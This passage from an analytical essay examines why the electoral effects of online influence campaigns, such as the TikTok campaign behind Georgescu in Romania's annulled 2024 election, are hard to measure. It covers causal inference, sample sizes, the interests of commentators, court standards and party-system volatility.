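In the chatbot experiments, researchers assign people to chatbots at random, whereas social media algorithms show people posts they are likely to watch. People who saw many of Georgescu's videos would probably have voted for him more often than others even if the videos changed nobody's mind. Eady and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring how each person's views changed, but someone already drifting towards a candidate may also start following accounts that share the candidate's material.

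The television studies in Russia and Ukraine got around the problem by comparing places that received the signal with places that didn't. TikTok is available everywhere, so researchers have no natural comparison group. They couldn't construct one for Romania afterwards because nobody had surveyed voters while recording what appeared in their feeds.

Even with the right data, researchers need very large samples to detect small effects. Detecting a shift of 0.3 points in vote choice with the method used in the American study would take about 45,000 people, 30 times as many as took part. Researchers would also have to recruit them months before anyone knew there would be a campaign. *The Great Data Standoff* describes another obstacle, the continuing fight between researchers and platforms over access to data under the EU's Digital Services Act.

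Several things usually change at once. Romania had high inflation, an unpopular coalition and a war next door.

Almost everyone who comments on an influence campaign has an interest in how large it seems. Ciolacu, who missed Romania's runoff by fewer than 3,000 votes, said that Russian interference had blatantly distorted the result and that annulment was "the only correct solution", according to Romania Insider's *Romanian Constitutional Court annuls presidential election, orders complete restart*. Georgescu blamed powerful interest groups for the annulment. TikTok had reason to play the interference down, since the EU could fine it. People who sell fake engagement have reason to exaggerate its effect, because their clients can't check how many votes it won them.

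A court ruling doesn't settle the matter either, because judges and researchers need different kinds of proof. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, considered the Romanian case in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). It concluded that a court needs genuine and objective doubts about the result, but that requiring proof of a changed result would be too strict. It also said judges shouldn't rely solely on classified intelligence, because the public can't verify it. The commission didn't rule on the Romanian facts. The annulment therefore shows that the judges thought the campaign could have mattered, but it isn't evidence that anyone had measured the campaign's effect.

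Counting errors are much easier to deal with than the effects of influence campaigns. In Bulgaria's October 2024 election, a small party missed the 4% threshold by 21 votes, then entered parliament after a recount. The Romanian judges could not have used a recount to find out how many people had voted for Georgescu because of a video.

### Do unstable party systems suffer most?

If unstable electorates were easier to sway, campaigns should do best where volatility is highest. The table lists the five elections in order of volatility. Romania's figure is for the parliamentary vote, and Moldova's is calculated with the main pro-Russian bloc as the successor of its 2021 equivalent.

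| Election | Volatility | Main online method | Did the side that stood to gain win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia 2023 | About 40 | Fake recording | Yes |
| Taiwan 2024 | 26 | Fake recording, AI news anchors | No |
| Romania 2024 | About 23 | Fake engagement, paid influencers | First round only, later annulled |
| Moldova 2025 | About 16 | Paid posting | No |
| United States 2016 | 4 | Accounts posing as Americans | Yes |

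The five elections show no pattern, and five would be too few to establish one. A win is also weak evidence that an influence campaign worked, since the Russian posts produced no measurable gain for the winning side in the American election.

The volatility figures also include the election that the campaign was trying to change, so a campaign that lifted a new party would make a previously stable system look unstable. It is better to look at the party system before the election. Soare, Spirova and Tufis (2025), in *Entangled Trajectories*, describe Romania's party system just before 2024 as relatively institutionalized, while Bulgaria's had been fragmenting since 2001. Yet the outsider's surge came in Romania. Bulgarian voters had already had several chances to vote for newcomers, whereas Romanian discontent had built up under a coalition of the two main parties.

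Instability may affect results more through election rules than through voters' minds. In Romania's crowded first round, 19.2% of the vote was enough to reach the runoff. An unknown candidate in an American presidential election would need well over twice that share to win against two parties that nearly everyone already knows.

Even if there were a clear pattern, it could reflect governments' strategic choice of targets. Moldova and Romania border Ukraine, Slovakia was sending it weapons, and China claims Taiwan. The countries Russia cares about most are often former communist countries with young party systems, so campaigns would be concentrated in unstable systems even if voters there were no easier to persuade.

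For example, suppose attackers run campaigns in 4 of 20 stable countries and 12 of 20 unstable ones. If a quarter of the campaigns in each group come before a surprising result, whether or not they caused it, there will be one such surprise in the stable group and three in the unstable group. Unstable countries would appear three times as vulnerable, although a campaign was equally likely to precede a surprise in either group.

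Stability hasn't kept foreign influence campaigns away from the United States. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) describes Microsoft reports that Russia, China and Iran all tried to influence the 2024 presidential election, and that Iran did so because of the war in Israel. Campaigns can target a country more because it is important than because its voters are easy to persuade.

Surprising election results also get investigated more. If Georgescu had finished fifth, the president probably would not have declassified the files, and the fake accounts might have appeared only as a line in a TikTok report. Unstable political systems produce more surprises, so people find more campaigns there. Researchers could reduce this bias by starting with the networks that platforms report removing and checking how the elections they targeted turned out, since most of those networks never became famous.
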